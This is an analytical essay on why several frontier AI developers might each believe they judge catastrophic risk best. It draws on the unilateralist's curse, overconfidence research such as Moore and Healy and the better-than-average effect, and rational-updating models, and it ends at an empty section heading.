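# Why each AI developer may believe it is the best-informed actor

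## What it would mean to be the best-informed developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, can build AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. Each can decide alone to train or release a system that might harm people who have nothing to do with the company. None of them knows for certain how great the danger is, so each acts on its own estimate. Leaders who think their estimate is better than their rivals' have a reason to trust it when the rivals disagree. Philosophers and economists have studied what happens when several well-meaning actors each follow their own judgment, and psychologists have studied how people come to rate their own judgment above other people's.

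### Five developers and one step

Suppose five frontier developers are each deciding whether to let an AI system run its successor's training with very little human review. Whether the outcome is good or bad, its effects would spread widely. All five have studied the question, and the leaders of each think they understand the danger better than the other four developers do. Four developers conclude that the step would do more harm than good, but the fifth concludes the opposite and goes ahead.

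Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and gave a simple model of it. Any one of N agents can take a step alone. No agent knows the step's true value V, which is its net contribution to the common good. Each agent's estimate equals V plus an independent random error, and the agent takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, an agent wrongly takes the step when its error exceeds −V, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so at least one acts with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

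Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error, so the step is bad but not obviously so. A single developer acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is 29% with two developers, about 50% with four, and about 58% with five, even though each developer is still right 84% of the time.

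For example, the five estimates might be −1.9, −1.4, −0.8, −0.5 and +0.3. Their average is −0.86, close to the true value of −1, but the developer with the +0.3 estimate acts, and one developer is enough for the step to be taken. The largest of five such errors averages about +1.16, so the most optimistic developer will typically see a step worth −1 as slightly worthwhile. If the developers had pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would have gone wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

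Good steps are rarely missed in this way. If V is +1, the five developers miss the benefit only when all of them wrongly decide against the step, about once in 10,000 cases. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out this asymmetry in a note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the published article. The asymmetry reverses when a single refusal is enough to block something. If a pause needs all five signatures, for example, the developer with the lowest estimate of its value decides whether it happens.

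In the model, nobody is selfish and nobody's errors are biased towards optimism, which separates the curse from the more familiar worry about a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that hurry because each gains from arriving early and bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. In his illustrative calibration, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would have stretched it to 69. Developers who cared only for the common good would have no private prize to chase but would still face the 58%. Real developers presumably face both problems at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect the curse directly to AI, arguing that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe,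 and that the least cautious may decide for everyone.

### Precision

So far all five developers have had equally good judgment. A developer that thinks it is the best-informed believes instead that its own errors are typically smaller than the others'.

Statisticians measure how well informed an actor is by precision, which is one divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the actor's errors. If one weather forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree and another's have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, their precisions are 1 and 1/4, so the first is four times as precise. If the first predicts 10 degrees and the second 15, and their errors are independent, the best combined forecast weights each prediction by its precision and comes out at 11 degrees. The better forecaster can therefore improve their own forecast by moving it 1 degree towards the worse forecaster's.

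The same arithmetic applies to the risky step. When V is −1, a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 acts wrongly 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. So when a step is harmful, the lone optimist is more likely to be one of the less precise developers. This is a reason for a lone optimist to be less sure of its judgment.

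The formula measures how close a developer's estimates are to the truth only if their errors average out to zero, as they do in the model. A developer whose estimates cluster tightly around a value one unit too high has a small variance but poor judgment, and it would act about half the time on a step worth −1. The 2013 working paper treats this optimism bias as a separate fault that makes wrongful action more likely even when only one agent can act. In what follows, the best-informed developer is the one with the most precise estimate of the risk in question, and tightly grouped estimates don't count as precise if they are consistently wrong.

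### Four claims that sound alike

If people at a developer say "we know more about this than anyone," they might mean that the company has the most data on its own models, judges the risk of catastrophe most accurately, knows the most about its rivals, or is the most careful or best-intentioned. Only the claim about judging catastrophic risk is a claim to be best-informed. The other three can be true of a developer whose judgment of that risk is the worst among the five developers.

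Having more data on its own models does not necessarily make a developer the best informed, because more data shrinks only some errors. It is still the most tempting substitute for being well informed, since every developer has more of it than outsiders do. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests in one kind of simulated environment. Each test has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 2. All the tests also share an error, with a standard deviation of 1, because the environment differs from the real world in some way that nobody has noticed. Averaging the results removes nearly all of the random error but leaves the shared error, so the developer ends with a precision of about 1. A rival runs only 100 tests, but in an environment whose shared error is half as large, and ends with a precision of about 3.4. The first developer would wrongly take a step worth −1 about 16% of the time,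 against 3% for the rival. Catastrophic risk also depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as what attackers would do with it and how well hospitals or power companies could defend themselves.

A developer can know a lot about its rivals without knowing more about how dangerous its own technology is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can gain ground by skimping on safety. Every team knows that a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so none misjudges the danger. The teams differ only in capability, which they may or may not know. If there are two teams, each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, and capability can add as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution, then the chance of disaster is one half when neither team knows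 any capability, including its own, and two thirds when both know both capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified this result by showing that knowledge of rivals can raise the danger if it reveals a close contest, or lower it if it reveals a gap so wide that the teams compete less. In both papers, this knowledge changes how hard teams compete but doesn't improve anyone's estimate of how dangerous a given level of safety is.

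Being careful is also different from being well informed. The five developers in the curse model all have perfect intentions by assumption, yet the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is still 58%. A careful developer can guard against its own errors by setting a higher bar for acting, but it will then miss more good steps than a precise developer would. For example, a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and which acts only if its estimate exceeds +1, will wrongly take a step worth −1 16% of the time. A developer with a standard deviation of 1 and a bar at zero makes that mistake equally often. But on a good step worth +1, the careful developer acts only half the time, while the precise one acts 84% of the time.

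Executives' public remarks are often about care or skill. Thomas's *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the delay of the company's Muse agent as an example of acting on safety without waiting for others. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss 'confident' industry can police AI safety* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as "very confident" in his company's and his industry's ability to proceed safely. In these remarks, neither executive says whose estimate of the risk is better.

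### What the belief does to a rival's restraint

Believing that it is the best-informed actor lets a developer ignore what other developers' restraint implies about their evidence. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains how to take that restraint into account. Suppose the step is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone studies it, and each of five developers then receives evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. If one of them gets favourable evidence, that evidence alone makes the step 75% likely to be good. But the developer's choice only makes a difference if the other four hold back, because otherwise the step happens anyway. If each of the four simply follows its own evidence, their holding back means that all four saw unfavourable signs. With one favourable sign and four unfavourable ones, the essay's formula gives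 a probability of about 4% that the step is good. The developer should therefore hold back too, and it can work this out without talking to the others.

In the essay's informal version, the agent accepts the others' verdict because "I'm only as sensible as they are". A developer that thinks itself best-informed rejects this premise. Suppose it still thinks its own evidence points the right way 75% of the time, but its rivals' evidence only 55%. The same calculation now gives 57%, and the developer goes ahead. It has learned nothing new about the step, but because it now trusts its rivals' evidence less, it sees their restraint as ignorance rather than strong evidence of danger.

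The example also shows that being the best-informed developer is not enough to justify carrying on. A developer that trusts its own evidence at 90% and its rivals' at 75% is the best-informed by a wide margin, if it is right. It should still put the chance that the step is good at only 10%, because the four rivals' combined evidence outweighs its own. If its own evidence were 75% reliable, it could justify carrying on only if it put the reliability of each rival's evidence below about 57%, which is little better than chance.

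There are better reasons to discount a rival's restraint, and none requires a developer to rate its own judgment above anyone else's. The rival may lack the computing power for the step, or fear a lawsuit. Its evidence may also overlap with everyone else's. The 2013 working paper concedes that real agents are likely to have information that is not independent. If all four rivals drew their conclusion from one published set of tests, their verdicts may amount to a single unfavourable sign, which leaves the odds even when weighed against one favourable sign. The essay adds that if the rivals hold back because they have all reasoned in the way just described, whatever their own evidence, then their restraint is no evidence about the step.

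People outside AI have also disregarded their peers' restraint. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so the governments' silence gave them no reason to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether publication was a mistake. They also admit that if Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to his peers, he seemingly would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, and that many readers will consider this a bad result. Since disregarding other people's restraint is sometimes right, a developer that does so should be judged on whether its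 reasons are good.

In the opening case, all five developers thought they were the best informed, but only the optimist's belief had consequences. The four cautious developers may have been just as conceited, but they would have held back anyway.

### At most one can be right

At most one of the five developers can have a more precise estimate of a given risk than all the others. If each believes that its own estimate is the most precise, at least four are mistaken, and if two tie for first place, all five are. More generally, if N developers each believe this, at least N − 1 are mistaken. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about AI and would apply equally to five surgeons. It doesn't identify which developer is right, if any is, so an outsider who knows only that all five hold the belief can give each developer, on average, at most a one in five chance of being right.

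The limit applies only where the developers are answering the same question. Each might correctly believe that it is the best judge of how its own model behaves, since those are five different questions. A developer might also argue that the step is less dangerous if it takes the step itself, because its safety techniques are better. Bostrom and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it, which is open to doubt for AI systems. Still, the argument is about V itself, not how well anyone estimates it. The developer has to estimate how much its techniques reduce the danger, and it can get that wrong. If its rivals disagree about how much those techniques help, they are all answering the same question and the limit applies again. The limit does allow all five to believe correctly that nobody is more precise than they are, provided they are equally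 precise, but that belief gives none of them grounds to dismiss the other four.

A mistaken belief can still be reasonable. Suppose five strangers each own a thermometer with a certificate that correctly places it somewhere in the most accurate 5% ever made, and none of them has seen the others' certificates. Each can work out that their own thermometer has about a 90% chance of being more accurate than four others picked at random. It would be sensible for each of them to bet that theirs is the most accurate of the five, but at least four of them would lose.

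## Three kinds of overconfidence, and how common each is

The thermometer owners all had accurate certificates, but nobody certifies judgment about catastrophic risk, so a developer that ranks its own judgment first relies largely on its leaders' opinion of themselves. For decades, psychologists have compared people's opinions of themselves with their actual performance. They have found several different mistakes that are often all called overconfidence, and a person who makes one may not make the others.

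### Three mistakes on one quiz

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Suppose a student gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz. She thinks she got five right, so she has overestimated her performance. She also thinks she got the best score in the class, but half the class did better, so she has overplaced herself. And she is 90% sure that she scored between four and six. If she gives a 90% range like this after every quiz, and only half of the ranges contain her score, she is overprecise, meaning she is surer than her accuracy warrants.

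A person can be overconfident in one of these ways and underconfident in another. If everyone in a class scores eight, a student who thinks she scored seven and the others five has underestimated her score but overplaced herself. Another student might know her average score and usual rank exactly but still be too sure of how she did on any particular quiz.

Researchers have studied the three kinds very unevenly. Moore and Healy searched a database of psychology publications for the word "overconfidence" and found that about 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, though a search for "better-than-average" produced another 146 articles. About three quarters of the overestimation studies can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because they rely on people's estimates of how likely they are to have answered a single question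 correctly, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of the answer has both overestimated their performance on that question and been too sure of what they know.

### Easy quizzes and hard quizzes

Moore and Healy measured all three mistakes on the same task by giving 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, the students estimated how likely each score from 0 to 10 was, both for themselves and for a randomly selected earlier participant. They did this again after taking the quiz but before learning how they had done.

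The students earned more for scoring well and for predicting their scores accurately. The predictions were paid under a quadratic scoring rule. If a student gave probability p to the score that actually occurred, she received 1 + 2p dollars, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she had given. A student who put 100% on the right score therefore earned $2, and one who put 100% on a wrong score earned nothing. Under this rule, a student maximizes her expected earnings by reporting what she believes. If she thinks she is equally likely to have scored five or six and says so, she expects to earn $1.50. If she claims to be certain of five, she earns either $2 or nothing, which averages $1.

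The table below shows the average results after each type of quiz. The last column is the lead students thought they had over the other participant minus their actual lead, so a positive number means overplacement.

| Quiz | Actual score | Believed score | Error about own score | Error about placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
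| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On easy quizzes, students slightly underestimated their own scores but thought they had beaten the other person by more than they had. On hard quizzes, they guessed that their scores were about twice what they had earned, yet thought they had done worse than the other person. They must have thought that person scored nearly 3, when the average was less than 1. Across the 18 quizzes, the more students overestimated themselves, the less they overplaced themselves (correlation −0.64).

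Before seeing a quiz, the students expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other participant, so they did not start out thinking they were better than other people. Moore and Healy attribute the reversal to people having imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. The students saw both scores after every round, but their errors did not steadily shrink over the 18 rounds.

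Unlike the other two kinds, overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. In earlier research, people answered numerical questions, such as how long the Nile is, by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the truth less than half the time. If people's errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range that is right only half the time means that their errors are about 2.4 times as large as they think, and their precision (the inverse of the variance) is about a sixth of what they believe.

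The quiz-takers did better than that, but they were still too sure. Their 90% ranges contained the actual score 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before a quiz, when they knew least, and about 86% afterward. Students who gave the widest ranges also tended to be furthest from the truth, so their confidence was somewhat informative. But their calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, erred toward overconfidence throughout. Moore and Healy add that other ways of asking for ranges change how overprecise people appear, but never make them look underprecise.

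### Better than average

The best-known example of overplacement involves drivers. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked people in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in the experiment. Among the Americans, 93% placed their skill above the median and 88% their safety. Among the Swedes, the figures were 69% and 77%. At most half of any group can be above its median, so at least 43 of every 100 Americans who rated their skill must have been wrong.

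Svenson had only 161 participants, but the result has held up. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 Americans. On their reconstruction of Svenson's scale, 91% rated themselves above the median for skill and 93% for safety. That scale had no option for being exactly average. When Koppel and colleagues added one, about 15% chose it for skill, and the share who rated themselves above average fell to 78%. The wording of the question evidently explains some of the effect, but not most of it.

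*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 published articles on people's tendency to rate themselves above their average peer. The articles covered 291 samples and 965,307 people, though five studies account for all but about 45,000 of those people. On average, people's ratings of themselves exceeded their ratings of their average peer by 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, about 78% of people rated themselves above average. The effect was almost the same for students and other people (0.77 and 0.78) and for women and men (0.63 and 0.61, in studies that measured both). It was smaller in older samples. In studies that compared European Americans with East Asians directly, the effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians, but the difference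 disappeared for traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness, which matter more in East Asian cultures.

What people were rating matters more for AI developers. The effect was 0.89 for personality traits but only 0.51 for abilities, and judging risk is an ability. In the seven samples that allowed a direct comparison, the effect was 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones, so most people rated themselves below average on the hard ones. Moore and Healy found the same reversal with their quizzes.

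Journals may prefer to publish striking results, which would exaggerate the effect, so Zell and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In one, they looked for a lopsided spread of results and filled in the studies that seemed to be missing. This raised the estimate, whereas correcting for publication bias would normally lower it. In another, they modeled how a study's results affect its chance of being published. This lowered the overall estimate to 0.72, or to 0.50 under the most severe assumptions. Under those same assumptions, the effect for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The general tendency to rate oneself above average therefore looks solid, but the evidence about abilities is much weaker.

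People also rate themselves more highly on vague or abstract qualities, and on qualities that other people can't check, according to research cited by Zell and colleagues. They suggest that people define such qualities in whatever way suits them. A cautious driver may think that good driving means leaving plenty of room, while a fast one thinks it means quick reactions, and each can be above average by their own standard. A survey of about a million American students who took a university entrance test in the 1970s fits this explanation. About 60% rated themselves above average in athletic ability, which is fairly easy to observe, but 85% did so for getting along with others.

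The bias probably doesn't come mainly from people claiming to be above average without believing it. Zell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outperform others on objective tests, and experiments in which the bias persisted even when people were paid for accurate predictions of their performance.

### Betting on one's rank

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested whether this kind of confidence leads people into markets where they lose money. Each participant had $10 and had to decide whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight people. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the number of places available, shared $50, and the rest lost their $10. If nine people entered a market with room for four, the five losers lost as much in total as the four winners gained. In half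 the rounds the ranking was random, and in the other half it depended on participants' scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz. Nobody learned their rank until the end.

More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it was random. Camerer and Lovallo also had participants forecast the number of entrants, to check whether they had failed to foresee how many others would enter. Judging by these forecasts, people expected the average entrant to earn less in the skill rounds than in the random ones. They entered anyway, presumably because they expected to do better than average.

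Entry was highest when participants had volunteered knowing that their pay would depend on skill. These volunteers probably had some reason to think they were good at trivia, but they judged their chances without allowing for the fact that their rivals had selected themselves in the same way. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect.

The result may not be reliable. Six of the eight original sessions included only men, so Danková and Servátka ran two similar experiments with both men and women (*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, 2019). They could not reproduce the main finding. In the first experiment, which had 118 participants, volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than other people, mostly because the women among them stayed out more often. This was sensible, because those women did worse than the men on the quiz about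 sports and current events. In the second experiment, which used an addition task that favoured neither sex, self-selection had no effect on entry. Gender alone is unlikely to explain the failure, since Zell and colleagues found almost identical effects in women and men.

The apparent difficulty of the market matters too. In *Overconfidence*, an online chapter on behavioural economics, Collins describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied how hard it looked to compete. Too many people entered the markets that looked easy, and too few entered those that looked hard.

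### Overrating one's own precision

A developer that wrongly believes it is the best-informed has overplaced itself, but it is ranking the precision of its estimates rather than a more usual measure, such as driving skill or quiz scores. Its belief therefore combines overplacement with a judgment about its own precision, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

Overprecision alone would not lead a developer to dismiss its rivals. Suppose that all five developers' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and that one developer thinks its own errors and everyone else's have a standard deviation of 0.5. It is overprecise, but it has not overplaced itself, and if it combined all five estimates it would correctly give each the same weight. Now suppose that another developer puts its own standard deviation at 1.5 and its rivals' at 3. It underrates its own precision but thinks it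 is more precise than its rivals, so it would give its own estimate four times the weight of each of theirs. Its estimate would then have half of the total weight, when it should have a fifth. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three mistakes, but it doesn't show that developers trust their own judgment over other people's.

Slight overplacement might not matter much either, because four rivals' combined evidence can outweigh even the best-informed developer's. In the opening case, a weighted average of all five estimates would favour going ahead only if the optimist thought its own errors were at most about a quarter the size of its rivals'.

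Few studies measure this kind of overplacement directly. Moore and Healy asked students to predict other people's scores, but not how accurate other people's predictions would be. The closest finding is perhaps one that Koppel and colleagues mention in passing, the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. But avoiding bias is only part of judging well, because someone with no bias can still make large random errors.

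Zell and colleagues included only studies in which people compared themselves with an average peer, so their figure of 0.78 can't be carried over to developers. They left out comparisons with particular people, and comparisons between people's self-ratings and their results on a specific test. A developer compares itself with a handful of named companies, whose published work it can read and whose former employees it may have hired. The effect probably doesn't vanish in such comparisons, since Zell and colleagues cite research in which people rated themselves above specific individuals. The studies also concern individuals, while a developer's estimate comes from many people, who may correct one another's mistakes or share them.

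### The objection from hard tasks

The same research gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the five developers in the opening case believe. Estimating the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe is very hard, and people usually rank themselves below others on hard tasks. In Moore and Healy's experiment, underplacement on the hard quizzes was nearly three times as large as overplacement on the easy ones. They also cite a study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants, even though, ties aside, half the students must win. If developers were like these students, each would think its rivals understood the danger better and would defer to them too readily.

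This objection rules out any simple argument from drivers to AI developers. However, people in these studies ranked themselves low on tasks they could tell were going badly. The students averaged 0.71 on the hard quizzes and thought they had scored only 1.50, so they knew they had done poorly. Judging catastrophic risk might be just as hard without feeling hard. Moore and Healy cite evidence that beginner drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. A developer that has released a dozen systems without a disaster might come to feel experienced in the same way. But if each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the developer would still get through all twelve unharmed about 89% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, the figure would be about 99%. The developer therefore learns very little from twelve uneventful releases about which of these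 risks it is running.

Research on rare dangers also suggests that the task may not feel hard. Moore and Healy count avoiding an unlikely harm as an easy task, because the harm usually doesn't happen. They point out that smokers overestimate their chance of lung cancer but still think they are at less risk than other smokers. Other studies have found the same pattern for breast cancer, terrorist attacks and SARS. A developer could likewise overestimate the danger of AI in general while believing its own systems are safer than its rivals'. This pattern is fairly well supported, but it concerns who is likely to cause or suffer harm. A developer could be right about that without being the best judge of how large the harm would be.

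None of these studies measures whether developers find the task hard, and developers' public statements would not settle the question. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* describes experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers expressed too much confidence, which helped them sell, and expressed even more when they competed with other advisers. Frontier developers compete for customers and investors, so they may sound surer than they are. A developer that privately finds the risk very hard to judge would have commercial reasons not to dwell on that difficulty.

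The vagueness of the task gives a more direct reason to expect overplacement. People at a developer can easily mistake having the most data, or taking the most care, for judging the risk best. If each developer chooses the standard by which it does best, all five can rank themselves first. The research on vague qualities supports this, and Zell and colleagues' finding that traits produce a larger effect than abilities is consistent with it. Vagueness about the comparison group made no clear difference, so vagueness about the quality itself seems to matter more. The support is weaker for tasks that are both vague and hard. The hard abilities researchers have tested include juggling and computer programming, where it is usually obvious whether someone has succeeded, so it is unclear whether vagueness would overcome people's modesty about hard tasks.

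Mistakes about catastrophic risk are also difficult to see. A developer that puts the risk of a release at 1% when it is really 10% will most likely see no catastrophe, just as it would if its estimate were right. People overrate themselves more on qualities that nobody can check, which suggests that hidden mistakes would inflate a developer's opinion of itself. Moore and Healy's explanation gives this argument less support, because it holds that having little information about other people exaggerates whichever mistake people are already making. They note that people think they are more likely than others to behave in common ways that are hard to observe, such as being honest, but that the effect reverses for rare behaviour. Hidden mistakes would therefore add to a developer's overplacement if the task already felt manageable. If the task felt hard, being unable to see its rivals' mistakes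 would make the developer think too highly of those rivals.

The leaders of frontier developers may also differ from most people. If ratings are roughly normal, Zell and colleagues' result for hard abilities implies that about 30% of people still rate themselves above average. Starting a company to build a technology that one considers dangerous probably appeals more to these people than to others. If so, the leaders of all five developers could overplace themselves even though most people in their position would not, and each could forget that rival leaders had selected themselves in the same way. This guess is plausible, but Danková and Servátka found no sign that self-selected participants were keener to enter a contest of skill. Testing it would require evidence from the developers.

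## How sound reasoning can leave every developer ranking itself first

Economists have found several ways in which everyone in a group can come to think highly of themselves without being vain, and these could explain the mistakes developers make when all five rank their own judgment first. A developer may have had good news about itself, picked the approach that looked best to it, or worked hardest on the skills it thinks matter most. Telling such a developer to be more modest would not help much, because it reached its belief by steps that each seem sensible.

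### Good news about oneself

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people can rationally rank themselves above average. They illustrate this with an example about drivers, which also appears in *Overconfidence?* (2007), an earlier version of the paper. In the example, a large population of drivers is split into three equal groups. Over some period, the best drivers never cause an accident, the middling ones cause one with probability 2/5, and the worst with probability 4/5. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which group they are in. Before driving, each person can only assign a one in three chance to each group.

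Out of every 15 drivers, five belong to each group. On average, all five of the best drivers avoid an accident, along with three of the middling ones and one of the worst. So nine of the 15 have a clean record, and five of those nine are among the best. A driver who knows only that they have had no accident should therefore put their chance of being in the top third at 5/9, or about 56%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

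(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

As a result, the nine drivers without an accident, 60% of the group, each think they are probably in the top third, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. The other six have had an accident, so they know they aren't among the best, and each puts the chance of being among the worst at 2/3. The group's beliefs still match the facts, because if nine drivers each have a 5/9 chance of being among the best, the expected number of best drivers is five, which is the actual number.

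This weakens the usual reading of the better-than-average effect. The drivers in Svenson's study who wrongly put themselves above the median may still have reasoned soundly from the evidence they had. Benoît and Dubra argue that rational updating can also explain why people tend to rank themselves below average on difficult tasks, because when most people fail at something, most have evidence that they are bad at it.

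The example also applies to frontier developers if serious incidents replace accidents. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of developer, which differ in how well they judge risk, and that worse judges are more likely to have incidents, with the same probabilities as the drivers. A developer without an incident would then be right to put its chance of being the best kind at 5/9, and on average three of the five developers will have no incident. But several developers may be of the best kind, and only one can be first. If ties are broken at random, a developer that knows only its own clean record should put its chance of being the best of the five at about 32%, which is higher than its initial 20% but still well below half.

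A clean record is also weaker evidence of good judgment when more developers have one. Serious incidents may be rare even among developers that judge risk badly. If the three probabilities were 0, 1% and 2%, then 99% of developers would have a clean record, but each of them could raise its estimated chance of belonging to the best third only from 33.3% to 33.7%. Nearly all developers could then rank themselves above average, but only very slightly.

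Whether rivals can see the news also matters. Suppose two drivers each have a clean record but don't know about the other's. Each should put the chance of being the better driver at about 65%, if a coin toss decides between drivers in the same group. Once they compare records, both should return to 50%. Frontier developers would usually know if a rival had caused a public disaster, so avoiding one gives a developer little reason to rank itself above rivals that have also avoided one. A private success, such as catching a dangerous flaw before release, can give it more reason. Each developer knows about its own private successes but few of its rivals', so several could raise their opinions of themselves at once without any of them making an error.

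### Choosing the approach that looks best

Choosing between actions can also lead a developer to overrate itself. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people who try to choose the action most likely to succeed are more likely to overestimate the chosen action's chances than to underestimate them.

Suppose a developer is choosing among three approaches to making a powerful AI system safe, each with a true 50% chance of working. The developer's estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so it might put the three at 47%, 61% and 52%. Each estimate is unbiased, but the developer picks the approach with the highest one, and the highest of three such estimates averages about 58%. Its estimates for the two it rejects average about 46%.

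Now suppose a rival goes through the same process, makes different errors and picks a different approach. On average, each developer thinks its own approach is more than 12 points better than the other's, although the two are equally good. If both pick the same approach, each thinks they are level. Neither ever thinks the other has chosen better. In *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) uses this mechanism to explain why each member of a group might think he or she is the best.

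Developers also choose how to measure danger, and this choice can lead a developer to think it is better informed than its rivals. Suppose there are three ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, and each catches 70% of them. A developer whose estimates have the same 10-point errors will pick the method that looks best and think it catches about 78%, while the other two catch about 66%. If its rivals use those other methods, the developer will conclude that they miss about a third of dangerous abilities and that it misses less than a quarter, when they all miss 30%. Van den Steen finds more generally that his mechanism leads people to overestimate the precision of their own estimates.

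The effect grows with the number of approaches and the size of the errors, and shrinks when one approach is clearly better. With three equally good approaches and errors of 10 points, the chosen one looks about 8 points better than it is. With ten approaches it looks about 15 points better, and with three approaches and errors of 20 points, about 17. With two approaches, one of them better by 30 points, and errors of 10 points, the effect is less than 1 point because the errors seldom change which approach looks best. Developers have many possible approaches to safety and little solid evidence about any of them, so the effect could be large for them.

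Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova looked for this effect in people. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, especially when there were more options, when the options were close in value, and when those values were more uncertain. A wish to justify the decision afterwards could not fully explain this, because the theory predicts that people already overestimate the option they are about to choose. In *From Noise to Bias*, a later paper on forecasting demand for new products, Feiler and Tong argue that people's forecasts are unbiased when they consider a product in isolation, but overconfident when they also select which product to make.

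These people were right to choose the option with the highest estimate, but they should not have gone on believing the estimate. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a Tuck School of Business article about the research, makes this distinction. A developer could correct for the mistake if it knew roughly how large its errors were. For example, if approaches typically differ by about as much as the developer's estimates err, it should move each estimate halfway back to the average. If the average is 50%, an approach that looks 60% likely to work should count as 55%. After this correction, the chosen approach will on average do as well as the developer expects.

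Van den Steen's agents don't make this correction because he assumes they have different priors, meaning they held different beliefs before seeing any evidence. An agent treats 58% as what it believes, not as a noisy measurement that happened to come out high, so it sees nothing to correct.

### Different standards of good judgment

Developers may also disagree about what good judgment consists of. In Santos-Pinto and Sobel's *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (2005), a task requires several skills, and people disagree about how much each one matters. They work on the skills they consider important and then judge everyone by their own view of what matters. If a city driver practises parking while someone in a cold climate learns to control a car in the snow, each can conclude that the other is a worse driver.

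Suppose that judging catastrophic risk takes two skills, testing models and foreseeing how people will misuse them. Two developers start with a score of 5 on both, and each can afford to raise one score by 4 points. The first gives testing a weight of 0.7 and foreseeing misuse a weight of 0.3, so it spends its money on testing and ends up with scores of 9 and 5. The second has the opposite weights and ends up with 5 and 9. Using its own weights, the first developer rates its judgment at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 and its rival's at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2. The rival, using its own weights, rates itself at 7.8 and the first developer at 6.2. Each would accept the other as an equal only if the other became about 26% better at both skills.

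If people in this model start with the same resources and differ only in their standards, each of them thinks nobody else is better. Santos-Pinto and Sobel also find that people rate themselves more highly when a task requires more skills and when people disagree more about which skills matter. This fits the earlier evidence on vague qualities. But in the main version of their model, nobody picks a self-serving standard, because people start with their standards and acquire skills to match.

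There may be no fact about which driver's standard is right, so each driver can be the best by their own. But accuracy is the only standard for being best-informed, so the developers' weights are beliefs about which skills make estimates accurate. If testing deserves a weight of 0.7, the first developer is ahead. If both skills matter equally, the two developers tie at 7. Their weights are opposite, so at least one developer is wrong about what makes a good estimate.

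The disagreement about standards thus becomes a case of Van den Steen's mechanism, in which actors hold different beliefs about what works and choose accordingly. Santos-Pinto and Sobel note that his basic model is formally a limiting case of theirs.

### The probabilities have to add up

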